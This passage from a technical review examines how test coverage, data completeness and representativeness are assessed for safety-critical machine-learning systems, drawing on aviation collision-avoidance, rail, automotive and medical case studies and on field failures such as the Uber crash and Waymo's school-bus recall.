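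The larger problem is that the two groups differ in size. The rice test sets contained 762 grains, and a classifier with 92% accuracy would get about 701 right and 61 wrong. A group of 61 contains fewer combinations than a group of 701 even if the errors are random. Suppose the training data had 100 equally common combinations, and each grain showed one of them. The larger group would be expected to lack about 0.1% of the combinations and the smaller group about 54%. Coverage would appear to predict errors, although this difference would arise only because errors are uncommon.

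Two of the paper's results fit this explanation. The difference in coverage tended to grow with accuracy, and higher accuracy also makes the groups more unequal in size. The one case with almost no difference was a decision tree on the yeast data. The tree was right 48% of the time, so its two groups were nearly the same size. Cody and Freeman describe no adjustment for group size. A simple one would be to draw random samples of correctly classified points, each as large as the group of errors, and check whether the coverage of the errors still differs from that of the samples.

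### Measures based on neuron activations

Experiments on coverage inside the network have been less favourable. Li and colleagues reported in 2019 that, in initial experiments with natural images, the neuron coverage of a test set did not correlate with the number of images misclassified. Cody and colleagues present their MNIST results as a refutation, but they measured combinations in the inputs, so both findings can be true. Dola and colleagues cite several studies, including one from 2020 by Harel-Canada and colleagues, as showing that neuron-based measures do not account for variation across the input distribution. They also cite work showing that unrealistic images raise scores on these measures. In their own comparison, they added 1,000 generated images at a time to existing test sets, using a different technique each time. Their measure, Input Distribution Coverage, rose by at least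 1% in 20 of 25 cases, while a neuron-based measure that counts unusually strong activations did so in six. Another internal measure, which scores how far an input's activations lie from those seen in training, rose by at least 1% in 17 cases, and its sensitivity did not differ significantly from that of Input Distribution Coverage. The comparison shows which measures respond to new kinds of image, but not which find more faults.

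### EASA's trials on aviation data

The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), written for EASA, describes trials of methods for assessing data completeness and representativeness. The consortium (Airbus Protect, the French national metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis) reviewed more than 80 references, chose the methods that seemed practical, and tried them on small public data sets and then on three aviation tasks. The tasks were collision avoidance for drones (which uses large tables of positions and speeds), detection of dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and transcription of air traffic control speech.

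| Method | Collision-avoidance tables | Damage photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis, to plot the data and look for gaps | Inconclusive | Useful | Unsuitable |
| Search for rare combinations of labels | Unnecessary, as the table is already full | Too few labels | Useful |
| Entropy, to measure how much information images contain | Unsuitable | Useful as a rough check | Unsuitable |
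| Cleanlab, software that looks for duplicates and wrong labels | Unsuitable | Partly useful | Unsuitable |
| Neuron activations | – | Suggestive | Hard to apply |
| Distances between classes inside the network | – | Inconclusive | Unsuitable |
| Expert checklist for representativeness | Usable, but sensitive to the chosen ranges | – | Usable where reference figures exist |

The collision-avoidance table was supposed to be complete, so the consortium expected principal component analysis to produce an even cloud of points. Instead, the plot had clear gaps, probably because each factor takes only a few separate values, such as 41 for the angle to the other aircraft. The table also failed the checklist, which the researchers attributed to their own choice of ranges for the distance between aircraft. They were not air traffic specialists and had labelled everything above 2,000 feet "safe", a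 range that contained about 95% of the rows.

For the photographs, the methods disagreed. There were only 37 images of lightning damage, so the consortium generated 20 altered versions of each. The new images filled much of the empty space in the principal component plot, which suggested better completeness, but the typical entropy of an image hardly changed, which suggested that they mostly redistributed existing information. Cleanlab found 143 near-duplicates among 3,659 training images of dents, which is useful to know before splitting the data. It also flagged three correct labels as wrong. Based on the pattern of neuron activations, the consortium thought the lightning detector had learned a robust representation, but the test set contained only three images.

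For speech, the researchers tried converting each recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring how closely two sets of recordings correspond. Comparing three spoken commands with an exact copy of them should have given a score of 1. Three runs gave 0.85, 0.88 and 0.66, because the first embedding model produced different embeddings each time. Other models were more consistent, but the scores still varied between runs, and the consortium did not take the method further.

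Simple labels worked better. A search for rare combinations of them showed that the recordings included few women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents. For the checklist, the consortium compared the speakers with published figures for aviation staff. Women made 25% of the recordings, but only 4.9% of the world's pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance technicians are women. Adding recordings of women with those three accents would make the data more complete, but it would also raise the share of women, which is already too high to be representative. The consortium could not check whether the mix of accents was representative because it found no figures for how common each accent is in aviation.

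The MLEAP Consortium recommends always combining several methods, some before training and some afterwards, and having experts interpret the results. Most of the tools measure data quality in general, none isolates completeness or representativeness, and each works with only some kinds of data. In the aviation trials, the consortium judged methods by the information they gave developers. It did not compare which test sets exposed more faults, so a combination of these methods has no demonstrated link to failures either.

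### From common failures to rare ones

All the experiments that counted failures used models that fail often. The classifiers that Dola and colleagues tested were wrong on between 1.5% and 29% of ordinary test images, and the MNIST network was wrong on 83% of images rotated by 90 degrees. With failures this common, researchers can easily compare failure counts between groups. If a detector failed on one image in a million, collecting 100 failures would take about 100 million labelled images.

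Researchers therefore create failures artificially, by rotating images or interfering with training, but this means they already know what kind of fault to look for. Cody and colleagues added the autoencoder regions to their list of factors because the closed loops and pixel values hardly change when a digit is rotated. Without those regions, they found no correlation between coverage and errors. If the developers of a road-obstacle detector have never thought of overturned lorries, they have no similar reason to add a factor that would reveal them.

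Even if coverage correlated strongly with the number of faults found, developers could not calculate a failure rate from it. In Dola and colleagues' experiments, the full digit and fashion test sets had nearly the same coverage, at 59% and 57%, but the digit classifiers were wrong on about 2% of images and the fashion classifiers on about 7%. Selecting test images because they are unfamiliar distorts the measured error rate further. A test set with equal numbers of covered and uncovered digits rotated by 15 degrees would show an error rate of about 11.5%, more than twice the rate for all images at that angle. Developers could correct this by reweighting the two groups if they knew how often each occurs in use.

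Dola and colleagues suggest targeting rare events by measuring coverage only within a thin outer shell of an autoencoder's latent space, because the outermost parts correspond to unusual images. The shell might hold, for example, nine millionths of the learned distribution. They have not yet tested the idea. Images in the shell would be unusual relative to the training data, but some could be common on the road.

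## Assurance studies: coverage worked out for particular systems

To report a coverage figure, a developer has to decide details that the general methods don't specify, such as where each range ends, how wide the bins are and which distribution the data should follow. Researchers have worked these out for a few systems. The most detailed studies concern neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. These networks take only a handful of numbers as input, so their inputs are much easier to cover than those of a model that processes camera images.

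### From 55 million cells to 76,416

VerticalCAS is a research system that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes close. It is a simplified version of ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems whose decisions come from a large table of numbers. In their completeness study of April 2026, Stefani and colleagues described its ODD with five variables:

- the altitude difference between the two aircraft, from −1,500 to 1,500 feet, in 100 bins;
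- the vertical speed of the pilot's own aircraft, up to 3,200 feet per minute in either direction, in 32 bins;
- the intruder's vertical speed, with the same range and bins;
- the time until the aircraft are closest, from 0 to 60 seconds, in 60 bins;
- the previous advisory, which has nine possible values.

Together these make more than 55 million cells, which Stefani and colleagues reduced in four steps.

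| Step | Cells left |
|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 |
| Put the intruder's vertical speed in one bin | 1,728,000 |
| Put the previous advisory in one bin | 192,000 |
| Remove altitude differences too large to lead to a conflict | about 153,000 |
| Remove encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart | 76,416 |

They used one bin for the intruder's vertical speed because the intruder always flew level in their simulations. They also used one bin for the previous advisory because it serves to keep successive advisories consistent and does not describe where the aircraft are.

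The third step relies on physics. Stefani and colleagues count a vertical separation of less than 100 feet as a conflict. The pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend by at most 53 feet per second, so if the intruder stays level, a conflict is possible only when the altitude difference in feet is no more than

100 + 53.3 × (seconds until closest approach)

Ten seconds before closest approach, the limit is 633 feet. At 26 seconds or more, it exceeds 1,500 feet and removes no cells. Stefani and colleagues report only the combined result of the last two steps, but applying this limit alone to the grid leaves about 153,000 cells. The final step removes the half of those in which the pilot's aircraft is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing.

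The data came from earlier simulations and had 1.97 million rows, each recording the state of an encounter at one moment. The rows filled 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. After the last two steps, they filled 2,001 of 76,416, or 2.62%. Coverage fell because those steps removed 69% of the filled cells but only 60% of all cells. A likely reason is that the simulated aircraft began to avoid the intruder about 30 seconds before closest approach, so many rows describe aircraft that were already moving apart.

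Nobody had designed the simulations to cover the ODD, so the low figures are not evidence against VerticalCAS. The study produced a list of the 74,415 empty cells, which developers can use to create new simulations. Filling them all would go well beyond EASA's "all pairs" requirement, which for the three remaining variables means covering 11,120 pairs of values.

### Whether the reduction loses dangerous cases

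Stefani and colleagues state that their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, but for the altitude limit this is true only if the intruder flies level. If the intruder can also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the limit ten seconds before closest approach rises from 633 to 1,167 feet. They acknowledge that the calculation would then have to add both aircraft's vertical speeds, but their total of 76,416 cells leaves out the additional altitudes.

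The claim is harder to defend for aircraft that are moving apart vertically. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 200 feet below a level intruder and descending slowly, 20 seconds before closest approach. Continuing the descent is safe, but if the network wrongly advises a climb and the aircraft climbs at an average of 600 feet per minute, it will reach the intruder's altitude just as the two meet. The altitude limit would keep this cell because a conflict is physically possible, but the final step removes it. That step assumes the aircraft will keep moving apart, which depends partly on the advice under test.

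A descending intruder causes a similar problem. If the lower aircraft descends at 500 feet per minute and the intruder above it at 2,000, the gap closes by 1,500 feet every minute, but the final step would still classify the encounter as diverging.

Ignoring the previous advisory can hide faults too. A network might give good advice in a new encounter but wrongly tell a pilot who is already climbing to descend. If all nine values of the previous advisory share one bin, a single test of the new encounter fills the cell for all of them. Even if the simulations had tested every filled cell with all nine values, they would have covered only about 0.1% of the original 55 million cells.

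The reduced grid can therefore support only claims about first advisories against an intruder in level flight. A safety case for an aircraft that may meet climbing or descending traffic would need the larger grid or another kind of evidence.

One alternative is mathematical proof. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) argues that simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every situation because they evaluate only a finite number of encounters. Julian and Kochenderfer calculated bounds on the network's outputs and used them to work out every way an encounter could develop. They proved that networks for vertical and for horizontal manoeuvres were safe under stated limits on how the aircraft can move, but found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed those limits. A proof covers the points between tests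 but, like the reduced grid, depends on assumptions about aircraft movement.

Proof tools can also find faults. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a Collins Aerospace presentation, describes an analysis of a Boeing collision avoidance network. The network always turned the aircraft away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Cofer considers very dense testing realistic for some simple systems with a few bounded numerical inputs, but not for models that process images.

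### Checking one parameter at a time

In August 2026, Stefani and colleagues studied representativeness using simulation data from VerticalCAS and its counterpart HorizontalCAS, which advises pilots to turn. They used the KL divergence and Cramér's V to compare each parameter separately with an assumed target distribution.

| Parameter | Bins filled | Assumed target | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
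|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VerticalCAS** | | | | |
| Altitude difference | 89.65% | Bell curve | 1.04 (fail) | 0.168 (good) |
| Own vertical speed | 64.35% | Bell curve | 1.55 (fail) | 0.236 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach | 100% | Uniform | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
| **HorizontalCAS** | | | | |
| Distance to intruder | 100% | Uniform | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) |
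| Bearing of intruder | 99.41% | Uniform | 1.12 (fail) | 0.278 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | 95.29% | Uniform | 1.16 (fail) | 0.556 (fail) |
| Intruder's speed | 100% | Uniform | 0.044 (excellent) | 0.020 (excellent) |
| Time to closest approach | 100% | Uniform | 0.002 (excellent) | 0.006 (excellent) |

These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the April study. The August study extended the altitude range to 2,800 feet in either direction, shortened the time range to 40 seconds, and counted the bins of one parameter at a time. Filling 90% of the altitude bins requires only that each of those bins contain data at some vertical speed and time, whereas the April figure of 3.36% counts combinations of all three parameters.

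To pass, a parameter must have data in every bin, and the rule also recommends a rating of at least "good" on both measures. Four of the eight parameters pass. Two of those are times to closest approach, which were almost certain to get a good result because the simulator recorded each encounter at a fixed rate as the time counted down. This produces a nearly uniform distribution whatever the aircraft do.

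The simulations restricted several parameters. The intruder in the VerticalCAS simulations never climbed or descended, and the pilot's own aircraft in the HorizontalCAS simulations always flew at 865 feet per second. Stefani and colleagues also assumed, without testing, that the samples were independent, although successive rows describe the same encounter.

### Why the two altitude ratings disagree

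The simulated altitude differences cluster within about 500 feet of zero, but the assumed target is a broad bell curve spanning the whole range. The KL divergence is 1.04, more than twice the "fail" threshold of 0.50, yet the same data count as "good" by Cramér's V.

The breakdown by bin in Stefani and colleagues' paper suggests that the disagreement comes mainly from altitude differences between a few hundred and about 2,000 feet, where the target includes many encounters and the data contain few. These bins contribute the most to the KL divergence. Stefani and colleagues attribute the disagreement to empty bins, which raise the divergence sharply but affect V less. However, the empty bins seem to be mainly at the ends of the range, where the target includes very few encounters. If the bell curve had a standard deviation of 930 feet, for example, ten empty bins at the ends would add only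 about 0.02 to the divergence.

Data this concentrated should also have a high V. If a central bin held 10% of encounters but its target share were 1.3%, that bin alone would contribute (0.10 − 0.013)² / 0.013 = 0.58 to V², so V would be at least 0.76.

A scaling factor probably explains the low published value. The formula in the August paper divides chi-squared by the number of data points, but the discussion describes a formula that also divides by the degrees of freedom (99 for 100 bins), which makes V about ten times smaller. Without this extra division, V for the altitude difference is 1.67, a clear "fail" that agrees with the KL divergence.

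The result for distance to the intruder supports this explanation. When data nearly match their target, the KL divergence is approximately half of V². The published V of 0.0212 would imply a divergence of about 0.0002, but the published divergence is 0.0236. Multiplying V by √99 gives 0.21, which implies a divergence of 0.022, close to the published value. The rating bands come from a measure without the extra division, so distance to the intruder should be rated "moderate" on V instead of "excellent", and would no longer pass.

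Even with the scale corrected, the target may be wrong. Stefani and colleagues chose both bell curves from expert judgement, and concede that realistic encounters concentrate near small altitude differences. The choice of target can decide the result. If the data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 250 feet, the KL divergence is 0.04 ("excellent") against a target with a standard deviation of 300 feet, but 0.81 (a "fail") against one of 500 feet. Developers could therefore turn a failure into a pass by changing the target, without collecting new data, so they need to set the target before they see the results.

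### Remaining-life prediction for bearings

Collins Aerospace and EASA had tried similar checks in ForMuLA, a project that reported in April 2023. They studied a neural network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment, for use by maintenance staff on the ground. According to EASA's summary, the project's claim is that formal methods can help assess whether such a model is stable, robust and consistent with its intended behaviour. A formal method proves a statement about every input in a region, such as that no small disturbance there can change the predicted life by more than a set amount.

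The coverage evidence concerned the data. To assess completeness, the ForMuLA team divided the ODD into subspaces and checked whether each contained enough examples. They demonstrated the method on combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, and judged the result by looking at a plot. Stefani and colleagues object in their April paper that the method has no numerical measure and does not specify how fine the subspaces should be.

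To assess representativeness, the team compared the lengths of individual flight phases with bell curves specified in the ODD, mainly using the chi-squared test with a fixed significance level as the pass mark. According to the account of ForMuLA in Stefani and colleagues' August paper, the team found that the test could reject data that looked like a good match. Changing the significance level could change the result, but the new level would need its own justification. Small or empty bins and limited data also made the test less reliable.

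The chi-squared statistic grows with the amount of data, so developers with poor data could improve their chances of passing by collecting less of it. They can prevent this by also setting a minimum amount of data and a limit on the size of the mismatch.

Neither check uses cross-validation, because both examine the data without training a model. The formal proofs apply to one trained network, so no results need to be transferred from several fold models to a final one.

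People still have to choose the regions and the properties to prove. One property the team examined was monotonicity, which means the output moves in only one direction as an input rises. A network that predicts a shorter life whenever vibration increases would satisfy this property, but it could still be wrong about a type of bearing damage that never appeared in the data.

EASA names scalability as the main challenge, and the same application is still used to test proof tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes three remaining-life networks of different sizes from Collins Aerospace, with three properties to prove. According to the benchmark description, such estimates could also inform pilots during flight. An error would then matter more than it does in a maintenance workshop, so the coverage evidence would have to be stronger.

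### Obstacle detection for freight trains

Camera images cannot be divided into a manageable grid in the same way. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) propose dividing them by how the trained network processes them. The University of Bremen team, working in a project led by Airbus, wanted to study obstacle detection for aircraft but did not have enough specifications and data, so they used freight trains with no staff on board as their example.

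They claim that regulators could already certify such trains under existing standards, provided that conventional, separately certified equipment performs most of the safety functions and only the obstacle detector uses machine learning. They call this a thought experiment, and at the time no such train was fully certified for open railway lines.

The coverage evidence comes from a mathematical analysis of the network's layers that divides all possible images into equivalence classes, which are groups that the network treats in the same way for the purposes of the test. A statistical test then uses these classes to estimate the remaining probability of a dangerous classification error, with an upper confidence limit. Peleska and colleagues argue that showing comprehensive test coverage requires using the network's structure. Deriving the classes from the network avoids the objection that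 people may choose the wrong factors, but the classes depend on the trained weights, so developers would have to repeat the analysis after retraining.

The threshold is a tolerable hazard rate of less than 10⁻⁷ per hour, or fewer than one dangerous event per ten million hours. It comes from the required safety integrity level, a grade in railway standards that sets how reliable a safety function must be. A threshold derived this way is easier to justify than a coverage percentage because it relates directly to harm.

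No single camera network has to meet that rate. The design uses three detection units, each with two channels, and accepts a result only if all three units agree. Otherwise the system switches to a safe state. If each unit misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the misses are independent, all three will miss the same obstacle once in a billion cases. By the rule of three, developers could check each unit's miss rate with about 3,000 random tests without a failure. Checking the combined system's miss rate directly with the same confidence would take about three billion.

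The saving depends on the units failing independently. If 1% of each unit's misses occur in conditions in which all three fail, the combined miss rate is at least 1 in 100,000, 10,000 times higher than if they failed independently. A lorry lying on its side at a level crossing could be such a condition if none of the networks' training data included one. Three thousand tests of each unit would be unlikely to reveal the problem. Peleska and colleagues suggest adding other technologies, such as radar, laser scanners and infrared sensors, which are less likely to fail for the same reason.

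They also left some values in their hazard rate formula open so that developers could insert reliable figures from experiments later. They limited the claim to speeds of up to 120 km/h because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains.

The argument does not use cross-validation, because the statistical test concerns one trained network. To establish independence by cross-validating each unit, developers would have to compare the units' errors on the same held-out images, and those images would have to include the conditions that cause shared failures.

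### The SMIRK emergency-braking system

SMIRK is a demonstration system that automatically brakes a car about to hit a pedestrian. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published the system's software, data and complete safety case, which follows the AMLAS guidance and contains 34 required items of evidence. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who did not write it.

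SMIRK's top-level requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A radar finds objects that the car would reach in less than four seconds, and a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The claim covers a deliberately small ODD of rural roads inside a commercial driving simulator. Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

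They set these limits for the network:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 metres | 93% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% |
| False detections within 80 metres | At most 0.1% per image |
| Repeated misses within 80 metres | In 99% of five-image sequences, no pedestrian missed more than once |
| Position error within 80 metres | At most 50 cm |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images per second |

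Borg and colleagues adapted most of these figures from an earlier study of pedestrian detection at crossings, partly to allow comparison with previous research, and took the 93% from a worked example in AMLAS. They took the four-second limit from the system on which they modelled SMIRK and checked it against braking distances at different speeds, which ties the limit to the physical hazard more directly than a precedent does.

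The limit on false detections is much stricter than the limit on misses, even though Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard. As they noted, the driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian, but a driver can do almost nothing if the car brakes suddenly for no reason.

The requirement for five-image sequences is stricter than the 7% limit. If the network missed 7% of pedestrians at random in each image, it would miss the same pedestrian at least twice in about 4% of sequences, four times the permitted share. To meet the sequence requirement, the random miss rate would have to stay below about 3.3% per image.

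A network could still have a rare failure mode while meeting all the limits on misses. Suppose it never detects crouching pedestrians, who make up one in 200 pedestrians, and detects everyone else in every image. It would miss 0.5% of pedestrians and fail in 0.5% of sequences, well within the requirements, but SMIRK would not brake for any crouching pedestrian.

The coverage evidence comes from grid searches that step through combinations of simulator settings. The team also held two formal inspections, one of the system requirements and one of the data specification. Reviewers from different organisations examined each document independently before comparing findings. Such reviews might lead the team to add a missing condition to the grid.

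The team followed AMLAS in verifying with data that had not influenced training in any way, so the final evidence does not depend on cross-validation. But because they generated the data themselves, the verification images came from the same simulator as the training images. Any variation missing from the simulator will also be missing from the verification data.

Borg and colleagues found that this particularly limits the validity of the negative examples, which are objects that should not trigger braking. A simulated cone or animal may be easier to distinguish from a simulated pedestrian than a real one is from a real pedestrian, and real objects are much more varied. The evidence is therefore weakest for unnecessary braking, the hazard with the strictest limit.

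To reduce that hazard, SMIRK has a "safety cage", a second check that rejects camera input unlike the training data. The cage may stop the car from braking for an unfamiliar object, but it could also reject a real pedestrian who looks unusual, so developers would need to test it on both. Borg and colleagues regard the grid as a necessary starting point and plan to add methods that search for scenarios likely to cause failures.

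### Adding scenarios to existing test sets

In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) started from existing photographs instead of a simulator. They studied one model that recognises stop signs and another that marks railway tracks in images. Their initial test sets were a German collection of traffic signs and 8,500 images taken from trains and trams.

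The process measures how many combinations of conditions the test set contains, adds images for missing combinations, and measures the model's performance again. A drop in performance indicates that the new images are useful. Developers can repeat the process with other measures, such as sensitivity to noise or patterns of neuron activation. In both case studies, the models performed worse on the extended test sets, so the process exposed weaknesses.

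The process uses the model's errors to decide which new images to keep, so this is not independent evidence that coverage finds faults. A fair comparison would add the same number of randomly chosen images and check whether performance dropped by less. Sahu and Carlan themselves observe that there is still no indication of how data-quality measures, including scenario coverage, help developers detect or reduce defects.

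They also expect many situations to remain untested however many images developers add. They recommend handling these with a monitor, similar in purpose to SMIRK's safety cage, that restricts the model's output when it receives unfamiliar input. They suggest using the failures that get past the monitor in operation to measure the remaining risk and to supply images for the next test set.

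## Field observations: failures that appeared after testing

When a model fails in use, the tests before release may have missed the fault for one of three reasons. If the test data lacked the condition that caused the failure, developers need new data. If the data contained the condition but an average concealed the failures, they can find the fault by breaking down the results they already have. If the world changed after testing, for example because a hospital bought a new type of scanner, no coverage figure from before release could have revealed the problem, so developers have to keep checking the model in use.

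### Pneumonia detection at another hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well neural networks for reading chest X-rays work outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. The screening was simulated, so no patient was at risk, but the study documents its testing much more fully than most field cases do. It used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. For NIH and Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues kept each patient's X-rays in the same subset when they split the data. They used the Indiana images only to test the pneumonia models.

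The table gives each model's AUC for ranking X-rays with pneumonia above those without.

| Training data | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | – | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | – | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays and 0.733 on NIH's. The pooled figure therefore overstated how well the model performed within either hospital. Developers who had only that figure would have seen a drop when the model scored 0.815 in Indiana, even though it did no worse there than at the hospitals whose data trained it.

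The cause was that pneumonia was far more common in Mount Sinai's X-rays (34.2%) than in NIH's (1.2%). As a result, about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one, without examining the lungs, has an AUC of 0.861. The networks could easily learn such a rule, since a network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each hospital.

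Zech and colleagues confirmed this by building training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. With 5% prevalence at each, the model performed consistently in Indiana. With 9% at one and 1% at the other, its score rose on pooled data from the two hospitals but did not improve in Indiana.

Keeping each patient's images together could not expose this shortcut, because it depended on the hospital, not the patient. Scoring the model separately on each hospital would have exposed it without any new data, and holding out whole hospitals would also have helped. On Mount Sinai's X-rays, the model trained at NIH scored 0.107 lower than the one trained at Mount Sinai, although part of that gap may reflect NIH's much smaller number of pneumonia cases. Neither check would necessarily catch a similar shortcut inside one hospital, where the networks could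 also tell departments apart.

The Indiana test also had a coverage problem, because only 39 of its 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.815 is therefore wide, from 0.745 to 0.885.

### A sepsis model in many hospitals

Hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside the medical-records software of the US company Epic, to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that when researchers tested the first version at hospitals not involved in its development, they obtained AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, so the model's performance ranged from useless to fairly good.

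*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes that version as a regression formula with fixed coefficients. Such a formula cannot adjust to a hospital whose patients or record-keeping differ from those in the training data, or to changes in treatment over the years. The spread of AUCs could therefore reflect conditions missing from the training data, changes since those data were collected, or both. Differences in how the research teams defined sepsis may also explain some of it. Whatever the cause, testing the model at each hospital before the alerts went live could have revealed the weak results. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

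Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees and is trained on each hospital's own data, so the training includes local patients and habits. In the multicentre study, which covered 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. This range is clearly better than the earlier one, although the two sets of hospitals were different.

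Local training also gives each hospital a different model, so good results at four health systems are evidence about Epic's training procedure, not about the model at a fifth. The multicentre study therefore recommends that every hospital validate its own model.

It also found that the second version raised many false alarms. The AUC does not reflect this because it does not depend on how common the disease is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the model flags 40 of them along with 190 of the other 950. It has found 80% of the cases, but only 40 of its 230 alerts, or 17%, are correct. Staff who receive nearly five false alerts for each correct one may start to ignore all alerts.

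### Failures hidden inside a label

Results can be broken down by hospital when the hospital is recorded, but *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) examines failures in subgroups that nobody labelled. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours in both the centre and the edges of the lung. These tumours look different on a scan and have different clinical significance, but a single label groups them as one condition. The paper reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

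A gap that large can have little effect on an average. Suppose 90% of tumours are solid and a model finds 95% of them, but it finds only 75% of the subsolid ones. Its overall detection rate is 93%, two points below the rate for solid tumours. The data are representative and contain every type of tumour, so developers would not discover the gap by adding more images of the same kind. The data would also pass a completeness check unless the check listed tumour type as a factor.

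The paper describes three ways to find such subgroups. Experts can add new labels and measure performance on each one, reviewers can look for patterns among the model's errors, or an algorithm can group similar images and compare error rates between groups. The first method depends on experts thinking of the right distinctions. The second needs enough errors to form a pattern, so it is poorly suited to rare failures.

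The algorithmic route requires neither the labels nor foresight, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that it can miss errors caused by a scanner setting. Such algorithms usually group images by the numbers inside a trained network, and training tends to make a network discard variation that is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Those numbers may therefore contain little trace of the scanner setting, in which case the affected images will not form a group. Methods that look for unusual inputs can also miss these errors, because a subtle change in how a scanner acquires an image can degrade performance without making the image look unusual.

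Recorded attributes such as age and sex remain essential for checking fairness, but they cannot replace this search, because clinically relevant failures do not always follow the attributes developers have available (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026).

### The Uber test-vehicle death

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's summary of its investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, describes a dry road with street lighting and an operator in the driver's seat.

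The car's radar and laser instruments registered Herzberg about six seconds before impact, according to KQED's account of the preliminary findings. At 43 mph, the car was then about 115 metres from her. The software could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and it predicted her path wrongly. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, when about 23 metres remained. Stopping from 43 mph takes about 26 metres under hard braking at 7 metres per second squared.

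WNYC quotes the NTSB's explanation: "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." A grid of light, road surface and type of road user would have put this crash in an ordinary cell (night, dry road, pedestrian), because it leaves out where people cross. Unlike overturned lorries, people crossing away from junctions are common, so developers did not need a huge random sample to encounter one. If they had listed this condition, one staged crossing at night might have exposed the fault.

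However, the NTSB's finding concerns the design, and Uber's recordings may well have included people crossing in the middle of a road. If so, the images could have passed a completeness check even though the software had no suitable way to predict where those people would go. Input coverage is useful only if developers also check how the whole system responds to those inputs.

Better tests would have addressed only one of several failures that night. The car's emergency braking system had been disabled, according to a KQED headline, and Tempe police determined that the operator was watching television on the job.

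### Waymo vehicles and school buses

In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo's driverless taxis after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how one of the taxis stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove around the front of it near children who were getting off. NHTSA's file contained only that incident, and the manufacturer had reported none. By December, Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for the same behaviour.

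Waymo explains the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA. Waymo's software includes a feature that moves the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no known problem around school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. Some cars then stopped correctly for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software calculated that they were blocking the bus.

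Here Waymo's software had changed, not school buses. This affects the test evidence much as a change in the world would, because a limit from random testing applies only to the system tested. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but on earlier software. Given the mileage, NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, after the new release. Both could be right if any earlier incidents had a different cause.

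A completeness check might have missed the fault. "Stopped school bus" is an obvious condition to list, and a test that ended when the car stopped would have passed. The failure came later, when one part of the software wrongly predicted what the bus would do and another part acted on that prediction. To catch it, developers would have needed to repeat the school-bus tests on the new release and require the car to stay still until the bus turned off its lights and retracted its stop arm.

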